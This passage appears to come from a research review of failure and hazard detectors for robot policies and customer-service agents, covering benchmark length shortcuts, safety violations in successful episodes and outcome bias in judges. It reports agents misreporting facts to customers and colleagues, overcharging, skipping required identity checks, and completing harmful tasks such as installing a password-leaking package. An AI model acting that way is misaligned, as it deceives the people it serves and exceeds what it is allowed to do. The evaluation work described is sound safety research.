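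The researchers devised this comparison after seeing earlier results, so they wrote down a plan for a second test before running it. The second test used a different robot model, GR00T N1.7, and 816 new episodes. The baseline scored 0.500 when recordings had a fixed length and 0.965 (95 percent interval 0.946 to 0.981) when recording stopped at success. The robot and the baseline were the same in both cases, which is strong evidence that the difference came from when recording stopped.

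Fixed-length recording avoids the problem, but it isn't always practical. A robot that has delivered the cup would normally stop or move on to another task, and whatever it does while waiting for the recording to end may have little to do with the original task. If a detector raises an alarm during this time, the developer also has to decide whether to count it as a false alarm.

### Comparing episodes over the same period

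Researchers can instead keep the original recordings and compare episodes over the same number of steps. *SAFE* does this by truncating episodes to the steps that every episode of a task reached. In one of its released datasets, with 298 successes and 202 failures, Li and colleagues found that truncation reduced the AUROC of elapsed time from 1.00 to 0.59. It also lowered the scores of simple detectors that need no training. One that looks for actions to which the robot model assigned a low probability fell from 0.88 to 0.63. These results support truncating episodes, but Li and colleagues didn't rerun the trained *SAFE* detectors, so the results don't show how much complete episodes would have raised those detectors' scores.

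The remaining 0.59 comes from combining different tasks. Within a task, every truncated episode has the same length, but some tasks have longer episodes and more failures than others. In one task all 50 episodes failed, so even the shortest ran to the limit. Without that task, the AUROC of elapsed time fell to 0.45. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate, estimated from other episodes, reached 0.84. A detector could therefore do well on such a test by recognising difficult tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a particular episode. That predictor needs labelled episodes of the same task, so it can't directly explain the results of *SAFE* on unfamiliar tasks. Reporting accuracy separately for each task removes the advantage of recognising difficult ones.

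Truncation also discards most of each long episode. On four of the FIPER tasks, the shortest episode is 16 to 24 percent as long as the longest. If failures typically begin after the cutoff, the part that remains contains nothing for a detector to find.

Later warnings require a different comparison, which medical statisticians use for patients still at risk at a given time. The researcher picks a step, such as step 20, and keeps only the episodes still running then. The researcher then tests whether the detector's scores up to that step separate the episodes that will eventually fail from those that will succeed. Elapsed time is the same for all of these episodes, so the baseline scores exactly 0.5.

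FIPER does much worse on this test. A quarter of the way to the step limit, its balanced accuracy was modestly above chance on Sorting (0.547) and Stacking (0.601). On PushT it was 0.533, which is not clearly above chance, and neither were its scores at later points, although it reached 0.712 on complete episodes. Sentinel's main detector scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on PushT a quarter of the way to the limit.

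The ranking of the detectors can also change. On Sorting, the audit compared FIPER, four other detectors and the elapsed-time baseline. In 14 of the 15 possible pairs, the method that did better on complete episodes did worse at the quarter mark. Without the baseline, the evidence for a reversal is too weak to rule out chance, so it doesn't justify naming a new best detector.

Later comparisons include fewer successes, and the ones that remain are less typical. On Sorting, 255 successes and 142 failures were still running at the quarter mark, but only 26 successes and 79 failures were at three quarters. Those 26 were the slowest successes, perhaps because the robot had fumbled and recovered. In the real chair task, only two successes reached the quarter mark, so the audit reports no score there because it requires at least five episodes in each group.

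### Equal time doesn't mean equal progress

After 12 steps, one robot may be holding the bowl over the plate while another is still trying to pick it up. A detector that recognises how far each robot has got could predict the outcome well, even though elapsed time is the same for both. Li and colleagues state that their same-step comparison doesn't control for progress.

The LIBERO-Spatial results fit this possibility. Li, Tan and colleagues compared the episodes with the distracting mug that were still running at each step. Disagreement between reworded instructions gave a weak signal from the first step, with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the other detectors were no better than guessing until about step 8. By about step 12, two of them had reached 0.70 to 0.79. Successful episodes in the original scene took a median of 13 steps, so many successful robots would have been almost finished by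 then. The detectors may have been responding to mistakes, to lack of progress or to both. The late figures come from only 85 to 175 remaining episodes.

*EgoOddball* comes closest to controlling for progress when it measures how much camera images add to a record of the robot's positions and actions. That record reveals much about progress, such as whether the gripper has closed and moved towards the plate. On 416 new episodes, elapsed time and task identity gave an AUROC of 0.500 at the quarter mark. Adding positions and actions raised it to 0.715, and also adding images raised it to 0.726. These figures are only descriptive because one task had too few successes left for the planned analysis.

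A second test used 1,248 episodes of two tasks. Adding images raised the AUROC by 0.0035 (95 percent interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), less than the 0.02 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. This suggests that most of what these detectors could predict was available from how the robot had moved. It doesn't show that vision is useless for detecting failure, because the robot chose its actions by looking at the images, so the actions already contain some visual information.

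### How much the length effect matters

A person supervising a robot knows how long it has been running and can use that to spot failures. If a task normally takes 13 steps and the robot is on step 20, something has probably gone wrong. Given the LIBERO-Spatial medians, an alarm at step 14 would catch a typical failure halfway through and would not go off during a typical success. Li and colleagues accept that elapsed time is legitimate information, but they object to crediting a detector's cameras or neural network for accuracy that a timer could match.

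How early the alarm sounds also matters, and FIPER does better on this than the elapsed-time baseline. On PushT, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy of 0.554 and false alarm rate of 56 percent imply an average credit of about 0.67 per failure, so its alarms came roughly a third of the way to the time limit. The same calculation gives the baseline a credit of only 0.11. The baseline's time-weighted accuracy was not significantly higher than FIPER's on any of the five tasks, and it was clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel.

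This protection is incomplete. The best fixed alarm time, chosen with knowledge of the test episodes, would have beaten FIPER on time-weighted accuracy for Stacking (0.646 against 0.617) and PushT (0.570 against 0.554). A developer couldn't choose the time that way in practice, but the figures show that a rule based only on episode length can still outscore a failure detector on this measure.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) proposes another measure that penalises late alarms. The measure assumes that a failure is obvious once the episode reaches its limit, so a detector earns credit only for the time it saves before then. It also avoids having to decide exactly when a failure began, which is often arbitrary if the robot can try again. An alarm at step 14 in the LIBERO-Spatial example would still earn credit, because it saves half the episode.

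Some detectors respond to more than time. On PushT, only 21 percent of the failures that FIPER caught had their first alarm after the point by which 95 percent of successful calibration episodes had ended. FIPER therefore did more than flag episodes that ran longer than successful ones, although a rule that did only that scored better. In another simulated experiment, a simple measure of how far the camera images differed from those in successful episodes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.76 among episodes still running at the same step.

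A detector that responds to images can also be unreliable. On the first 12 steps of the real chair episodes, a similar measure separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. Blurring the images lowered the AUROC to 0.47, and covering their centre with a black rectangle lowered it to 0.33. These changes made the images less familiar to the detector but didn't affect the outcomes of the episodes. The original 0.94 is also uncertain because it comes from only ten successes and ten failures.

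These audits show what scores well on a test. Finding out what a detector has learned requires experiments on the detector itself, like the pauses described earlier.

### Software agents and the last step

Software agents usually decide for themselves when to stop, so their failures need not be longer than their successes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this on agents that handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Only 64 of the 660 runs in the test set succeeded. A program determined success by checking the final state of the database, so the agent's closing message did not affect the result.

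Across both domains, transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.640, and the number of steps with 0.716. But the effect of length depended on the domain. Airline agents tended to work longer before giving up, so length had an AUROC of 0.740 there. In the shop, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUROC was 0.456. A detector that learned to associate long runs with failure in the airline domain would do worse than guessing in the shop.

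Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that reads the agent's internal activations before each action. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each activation in successful runs, then scores a new run by its largest departure from them at any step. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787, which fell to 0.679 after a statistical correction for transcript length. A detector that compared the run's text with that of successful runs scored 0.551 before the correction and 0.543 after it. Length therefore accounts for part of the internal detector's success, but a useful signal remains.

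A second task was to identify the step at which a run went wrong. On three of the datasets, always choosing the last step was correct 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, compared with 31, 53 and 12 percent for the internal detector.

Naming the last step did so well because of how the researchers had defined the labels. They replayed each run to find the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 had such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, and by convention the label marked the point where it gave up, usually near the end. Among failures where replay could confirm such an action, naming the last step was little better than guessing.

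Step labels can therefore contain a timing shortcut too. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position-only rule from the accuracy of the method being tested. They made 30 such comparisons across several benchmarks, and the method reliably beat the position rule in six. All six involved finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, where mistakes don't cluster at one position.

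Their labels concern failure and not harm, even though they call an action "harmful" if it makes the goal unreachable.

### Hazard detectors near and far from completion

None of these audits tests a hazard detector or runs the crossed test from the theory section, which varies danger and distance to completion separately. All of them use failed tasks as the positive cases, so every balanced accuracy and AUROC above counts an unsafe success as a success.

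The length effect could also distort tests of hazard detectors. Suppose half the episodes last 13 steps and half last 28, and every step has a 1 percent chance of a violation. Then 12 percent of the short episodes and 25 percent of the long ones contain a violation. Elapsed time would predict violations with an AUROC of about 0.60, even though no step is more dangerous than any other. If recording stops at the first violation, the effect can reverse, because unsafe episodes then tend to be short. A developer can check for either effect by comparing the lengths of safe and unsafe episodes.

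Comparing episodes at the same step would remove the influence of elapsed time, but progress could still affect the scores, so a hazard detector would need the crossed test as well.

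## Benchmark counts of unsafe successes and harmless failures

A failure detector can substitute for a hazard detector only where failure and harm usually occur together. Several benchmarks from 2026 score task completion and violations separately, so their results show how often failure occurs without harm, or harm without failure.

### Robot arms that finish the task

*SafeVLA-Bench* has the largest of these counts for robots. Fan and colleagues ran 24 policies on tasks from LIBERO and RoboCasa, leaving the tasks and success tests unchanged and recording forces and positions throughout. Eighteen policies ran 800 episodes each on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, and nine ran 900 each on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, for a total of 22,500 episodes. Three of the policies ran on both sets of tasks. The researchers then checked eight kinds of constraint.

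| Constraint | Limit | Tabletop episodes over the limit | Kitchen episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | not measured | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | not measured | 1.0% |
| Highest force in any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
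| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm | 0% | not measured |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Contact between parts of the arm | none allowed | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Each percentage covers only the tasks to which that limit applies. Opening a drawer, for example, requires touching and moving furniture, so that task is exempt from the limits on both. Each task has three to seven limits, and an episode is unsafe if the robot breaks any of them.

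Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90 percent of their episodes on average, but between 18 and 28 percent of all their episodes, including failed ones, were unsafe. In the kitchen, between 38 and 56 percent of each policy's successful episodes were unsafe. When only successful episodes are counted in both settings, the average policy broke a limit in about 20 percent of them on the tabletop and 46 percent in the kitchen.

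Ranking policies by safety gives a different order from ranking them by success. On the tabletop tasks, GR00T-N1.7 completed more episodes than OpenVLA-7B (94.2 against 69.4 percent) but stayed within the limits less often (72.0 against 77.4 percent). The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, ranked sixth of nine for safety. Fan and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Within a single set of tasks, τ was 0.34, and the most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five sets.

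Ranking the policies by the severity of their violations gives a third order. Forces of 201 N and 500 N both break the 200 N limit, so Fan and colleagues also score how far each episode exceeded it. The score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at a severe level, usually twice the limit, so a 300 N impact scores 0.5. Among the kitchen policies, π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst average severity.

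Robot inactivity had little effect on the safety rates. In 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task set, the robot touched something in every episode. Leaving out the episodes without contact changed no safety rate by more than 3.8 percentage points.

### A violation halfway through lifting a pot

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 66 simulated scenes with built-in hazards, such as hot cookware or a forbidden zone near the edge of a table. At every step, it calculates a margin for each hazard, for instance the robot's distance from a hot surface minus the minimum allowed distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive one is a warning.

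In one episode, a robot successfully lifts a pot, but its arm briefly crosses a spatial safety boundary near the middle of the episode. The arm is also too close to a heat source for about 40 percent of the episode, which puts it in the warning range but never in the violation range. At least one safety margin is in the warning or violation range for 62 percent of the episode.

A task-success label leaves out the violation, as in the cup episode. The margins also show the long exposure to heat, which a violation label alone would not record.

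Lyu and colleagues report full results for four policies, and the more successful ones were also safer. OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest policy, was unsafe in 12.5 percent of its successes, compared with 37.5 percent for ACT, the weakest. Fan and colleagues found no such trend among five kitchen policies that started from the same conditions. Their success rates ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 percent, but their safety rates stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 percent. One likely reason is that Lyu and colleagues made the hazards part of the task's difficulty, so precise movements improve both success and safety. In the kitchen, a robot can often hit a cupboard without reducing its chance of success.

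### What a perfect failure detector would miss

A perfect failure detector would raise an alarm in every episode that will fail and in no others. The published rates are enough to calculate how well it would detect hazards. The last column gives its balanced accuracy with violations, rather than failures, as the positive cases. The other columns are percentages of all episodes.

| Tests | Safe success | Unsafe success | Harmless failure | Harmful failure | Balanced accuracy for violations |
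|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, 18 policies | 75.0 | 17.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| Kitchen, nine policies | 29.5 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 25.7 | 0.55 |
| Hazard scenes, OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Hazard scenes, RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 0.60 |
| Hazard scenes, DP | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 0.59 |
| Hazard scenes, ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 0.57 |

On the tabletop, the detector would miss more than four fifths of the unsafe episodes because nearly all of them end in success. In the kitchen, it would catch half of the unsafe episodes but raise an alarm in 40 percent of the safe ones. In the scenes with built-in hazards, it would catch 71 to 76 percent of the unsafe episodes and raise an alarm in 47 to 61 percent of the safe ones.

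All six values are above 0.5, so failure carries some information about danger. In a comparison of 18,000 episodes, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58 percent of failures and 22 percent of successes. A real detector also gives graded scores, so it might pick up clumsy movements in episodes that end well. But getting better at predicting failure would only bring its results closer to the figures in the table.

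### Training a policy with safety labels

Fan and colleagues trained Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅ policy on pairs of successful episodes. Before that training, the policy completed 99.5 percent of its test episodes on one set of tabletop tasks. In 1,600 new episodes, it succeeded 1,577 times and broke a limit in 202 of those successes, almost always by pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm. The researchers matched unsafe successes with safe ones from the same starting position, which gave them 607 pairs.

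They then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that shifts a policy towards the preferred member of each pair and away from the other. On 200 test episodes with new starting positions, the safety rate rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training runs. Average success fell slightly, to 98.7 percent. The size of the safety gain is uncertain because the three runs varied, reaching 88.5, 89.5 and 94.5 percent.

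For comparison, training the policy to imitate a random selection of its own successes, which requires only a success label, gave a safety rate of 84.0 percent. Imitating only safe successes gave 86.0 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from contrasting safe and unsafe episodes directly.

### How much depends on the limits and the simulator

All these rates depend on where the researchers set the limits. Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with different limits, and the table shows the average share of successes that were unsafe.

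| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Bystander objects may move 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Carried objects may tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All limits relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The 200 N limit comes from a standard for robots that work alongside people, but these simulated scenes contain no people. The force that causes damage also depends on what the robot hits, so one limit can't suit both a steel cupboard and a wine glass. The about 46 percent of kitchen successes labeled unsafe broke these particular limits, but they may not all have hurt someone or damaged something in a real kitchen.

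Policy rankings were more stable than the rates. Under six moderate changes to the limits, agreement with the original order averaged 0.84 on Kendall's scale. But raising the force limit to 500 N changed which policy was safest in each of the five task sets, so a small lead in safety is weak evidence that one policy is safer than another.

Simulated forces are also imprecise. The simulator calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short impacts and makes their measured size partly an artefact of the simulation. In the typical tabletop episode with excessive force, the longest stretch above the limit lasted a single control step, or 50 milliseconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for two steps in a row, 64 percent of tabletop force violations and 30 percent of kitchen ones disappeared. Under this stricter count, the 15 most successful tabletop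 policies still had 10 to 22 percent unsafe episodes, and 26 to 46 percent of kitchen successes remained unsafe. Short impacts are also hard to predict because the force crosses the limit with little gradual buildup.

Some tasks may make a violation nearly unavoidable. Whenever a policy successfully moved an object from a drawer to the counter, it broke a limit along the way. Either the limit is too strict for this task or none of the nine policies had learned to do it gently, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

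Fan and colleagues provide a little evidence from a real robot. They ran one policy on a cheap arm for 40 episodes, and one author labelled each episode from video for two of the eight constraints. Four of the 26 successes were unsafe. In all four, the object slipped or fell before its intended release but ended up in the box.

### Customer-service agents that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas report a similar count for software agents in *Beyond Task Completion*, which shares its main title with the study of computer-operating agents but is a different paper. They tested agents on airline and shop customer requests like those in Naagarajan and Streif's study, where success depends largely on the final state of a database. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, adds six requirements. The agent must follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, report data accurately, do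 what it claims to have done, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged each transcript, and they counted a success that failed any requirement as a "corrupt success".

GPT-5, also one of the agents, completed 79 percent of the shop tasks but only 58 percent without a breach, so about 27 percent of its successes were corrupt. The share was about the same on the airline tasks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it was about 56 percent on the shop tasks and 38 percent on the airline tasks. Mistral Large 3 had the highest shares, 76 and 78 percent. It completed more shop tasks than Kimi (68 against 61 percent) but fewer without a breach (16 against 27 percent). Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

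The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline and confirmed about 95 percent of them. GPT-5 therefore raised few false alarms there, but the check did not measure how many breaches it missed in the runs it passed.

Some of the confirmed breaches could easily cause harm. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, saw that the membership was regular, and passed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The colleague might have paid compensation because of that note, but the run counted as a success because the database was unchanged. Another agent booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. A third charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69.

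Other breaches are much less serious, such as an unnecessary transfer to a human or an explanation of a rule that leaves out an exception. The simulation also caused some breaches. In one run, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed a new booking, so the agent had no chance to make it. The run still counted as a success because the scoring program checked that the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, as the customer wanted, the run would have failed.

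Minor breaches matter even more in the results of *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). The paper introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. On a later version of the customer-service tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 runs but broke at least one procedure in 48 of them (83 percent).

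That figure doesn't mean that 83 percent of the perfect runs were dangerous. In 449 of the 723 breaches recorded across all of Claude's runs, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. This is a formatting breach that the customer would probably never notice. Claude also failed 30 times to check that a change had gone through, and 11 times did arithmetic without the required calculator. These shortcuts are harmless unless a change fails or a sum is wrong.

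The most worrying breach came from another model, o4-mini, which in seven cases changed an account without first doing the required identity check. That could let a stranger take over someone's booking. Yet o4-mini had the highest average compliance score of the three models, 62.9 out of 100, while Claude had the lowest, 57.6. A hazard detector trained to treat all these breaches as equal would mostly learn to recognise the formatting mistake. A developer who wants to predict harm needs to label breaches by their possible consequences before training.

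### Inability counted as safety

Failing at a task can also make an agent look safe, if the task itself is harmful. AgentHarm tests software agents with requests for harmful work that takes several steps. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited how such benchmarks compute their scores. Each of the 44 AgentHarm tasks they used has a list of grading criteria, and an agent's harm score is the average share of the criteria that it meets. The audit defines safety as

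safety = 1 − average share of criteria met.

If a task has five criteria, an agent that refuses meets none of them and gets a safety score of 1. An agent that tries to do the task but calls the wrong tool and achieves nothing also gets 1. An agent that meets two criteria before getting stuck gets 0.6. AgentHarm records refusals separately, but they don't affect this score.

Wang and colleagues compared 18 models across three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest safety score, 0.89. In one of the other benchmarks, only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid, so it may have failed at some of the harmful tasks too. It may also have refused many of them, and the score doesn't separate failures from refusals.

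Despite the paper's title, the audit did not show that AgentHarm mostly measures a lack of ability. The researchers combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into a measure of capability, which had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. After adjusting for capability, they found no clear link between AgentHarm safety and success on those tasks. The estimate was negative (−0.23), as one would expect if less able agents look safer, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.79 to 0.23. With about 18 models, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

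Across the 18 models in the audit's table, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and the developers' published GPQA scores is about 0.12, so models with less knowledge were not generally rated safer. This is only a rough check, because knowledge differs from skill with tools, and a model can answer science questions well but still fail at a task with many steps.

There is some evidence that the score reflects willingness to help with harmful requests. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer forbidden questions), with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The estimate excludes two models without valid AgentHarm results, and under favourable assumptions about them the interval would include zero.

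### Separating inability from restraint

One fix is to give a separate label to runs that never reach the risky point, as the benchmark OpenAgentSafety does. Suppose a capable agent gets stuck before that point in 40 of 100 runs and causes harm in 30 of the other 60. A weaker agent gets stuck in 80 of 100 runs and causes harm in 15 of the other 20. The weaker agent looks safer over all runs, with harm in 15 percent compared with 30 percent for the capable agent, but it causes harm in 75 percent of the runs that reach the risky point, compared with 50 percent for the capable agent.

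Both figures are useful. The first estimates how often the agent causes harm at its current skill level, and the second estimates how it behaves when it has the opportunity to cause harm. An agent that refuses at the start also never reaches the risky point, so a benchmark needs to distinguish refusing from getting stuck. Otherwise, excluding runs that never reach that point would also exclude the most cautious behaviour.

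A second repair, described earlier, is to leave a risky task out of an agent's safety score if the agent can't complete the task's harmless twin. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 212 risky programming tasks, including some that require the agent to install a software package that secretly sends out passwords. AgentHarm also has harmless versions of its tasks, but an agent that fails one still has the matching harmful task counted in its score.

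Feng and colleagues detect harm with programs that inspect the consequences of an agent's actions, such as the records of the server that would receive the passwords. They score completion of the risky task separately, so an agent that avoids harm by leaving the work unfinished gets no credit for completion. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the programming tool Claude Code, completed 92.0 percent of the harmless twins but caused harm in 20.9 percent of the risky tasks that counted.

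Matching makes models harder to compare. A weak agent fails more of the twins, so its safety score covers fewer and probably easier tasks than a strong agent's. Comparing two agents only on tasks whose twins both agents completed would avoid this, but it leaves fewer tasks. Completing the twin once also doesn't guarantee that the agent could have completed the risky task on a particular run.

### Why the shortcut can point either way

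A detector learns to treat progress as safe or dangerous depending on the tasks in its training data. Outcome labels mark completion as good in ordinary tasks, so a detector trained on those tasks learns to lower its risk score as the agent gets closer to finishing. In harmful tasks scored like AgentHarm's, completion is bad, so the detector learns to raise the score instead.

Mixing ordinary and harmful requests doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of each, and the agent completes half of each kind. The developer labels ordinary failures and harmful completions as unsafe, and everything else as safe. Half of both the completed and uncompleted runs are then unsafe, so completion alone doesn't predict the label. But a detector that can tell the two kinds of request apart can still predict every label from the request type and whether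 the agent finished.

Such a detector would not need to detect a leaked password or a skipped identity check. It would give a low score to an agent that leaked customer data just before finishing an ordinary report, because the request was ordinary and nearly complete. It would also give a low score to an agent that did real damage while attempting a fraud and then got stuck, because the harmful request was making no progress.

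Training data can break this pattern if it includes ordinary tasks that agents complete both safely and unsafely, with labels for the harm itself. The tasks from Feng and colleagues are suitable because agents can finish many of them by either a safe or a harmful route. If both routes are common in the data, the detector can no longer use an agent's closeness to finishing to predict which route it took.

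## Experiments on human and model judges who can see the result

Harm labels often come from a person or language model that judges an episode by reading its record afterward. This judge has usually seen how the episode ended. If seeing the ending changes the verdict on what happened along the way, a label meant to describe the robot's conduct will partly reflect whether it succeeded. A detector trained on such labels can then learn the same shortcut as one trained on outcome labels.

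A judge could label the cup episode "safe" despite the blow to the forearm for three reasons. A judge who sees only a photo of the cup on the tray has no evidence of the blow and needs more than the photo. A judge who sees the whole video but only has to decide whether the robot delivered the cup has no reason to report the blow and needs a different question. A judge who watches the video and has to rate its safety may still be lenient because the cup arrived, an error psychologists call outcome bias. This judge probably needs a video that stops before the delivery.

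### Outcome bias in people

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

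Across seven such pairs, the version with the good result scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated it higher in 44 percent of the comparisons, lower in 9 percent and the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably hid part of the effect.

The students may have taken the death as a sign that the doctor had overlooked something, so Baron and Hershey repeated the experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to overlook. When a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, his decision scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

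Their last experiment paired the better result with the worse decision. Participants read about a fellow student who drew cards for both of them, and each red card won them $20 apiece. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, but after a red card the unknown deck is the better bet, so the student chose worse in the version where both draws won. Participants trusted the student more in that version. Of the 29 who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

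The effect has held up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people one version each of the bypass case. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The replication used only this case. No group rated the decision without seeing a result, so the study doesn't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

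Knowing that results shouldn't count doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey had reminded the students to rate the thinking behind each decision, and seven of the eight they questioned afterwards agreed that the result was irrelevant, but those seven still showed the bias. Most people in the replication thought that the result *should* count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. A developer who tells annotators to ignore whether the cup arrived should therefore expect some of the bias to remain.

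### Near misses

Luck can also make a dangerous decision look like a good one. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented a failure. The near-miss manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, and both were rated significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who had information about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

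PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a similar experiment from Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), *Understanding the past*. In it, 142 pilots read about flights that had taken off into doubtful weather with a pilot who was not qualified to fly on instruments. Some flights landed without incident, some entered cloud and turned back safely, and some entered cloud and crashed. PsyPost reports that the participants judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights, and that they judged the uneventful flights to involve better decisions and less risk than the crashes.

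This means human annotators may well record a close pass as a good delivery, so they may not supply the near misses that outcome labels omit.

### When a result is fair evidence

Annotators often know less than the participants in these experiments, so it can be reasonable for them to consider the result, as Baron and Hershey accept. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something about it from the result, and results from a series of similar decisions help estimate the risk of the next one.

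Suppose half of a company's robots run a careful program that hits someone in 2 percent of deliveries, and the other half run a careless program that does so in 20 percent. After a collision, the chance that the robot was running the careless program is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or 91 percent. After a delivery without a collision, it is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98), or 45 percent, just below the initial 50 percent. So an accident is strong evidence of carelessness, while a single delivery without one is only weak evidence of care. A judge who already knows which program the robot was running learns nothing about its carelessness from either result.

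The same reasoning could justify some of the lenient ratings for near misses, since surviving a risk is slight evidence that the risk was small. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure.

### Support-desk runs with known faults

Experiments on language-model judges need records whose faults are known exactly, because otherwise a disagreement could be the annotator's mistake. Mohammadi built such records for *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A scripted agent always follows the procedure, which is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, issue the refund or pass the case to a human, and reply. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so every later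 response still comes from the simulation. The simulated payment system doesn't enforce the procedure, so it will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

This produced 400 runs to judge. Of these, 100 were clean and 300 contained a single fault, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. For four of the fault types, the reply to the customer is identical to the one in the clean run.

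Two judges used the same language model, Qwen2.5 14B. One saw only the request and the final reply and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The other saw every step and had to check each one against the procedure. Mohammadi measured recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, and also paired discrimination, defined as

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

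Δ is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 for a judge that flags both at the same rate, even if its recall is high.

| Injected fault | Reply changed | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
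| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before a refund or handover | yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged three quarters of the refunds paid without an eligibility check, but it could not have detected the missing check, because its input for each of these runs was identical to its input for the clean original. It tended to flag replies that announced a refund, including 13 of 17 full refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee among the clean runs. The two faults with the highest recall among the first four occur only in cases where a refund is due, so their recall reflects this high rate of false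 alarms. When Mohammadi reran the judge two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the first four faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent, while Δ stayed at zero.

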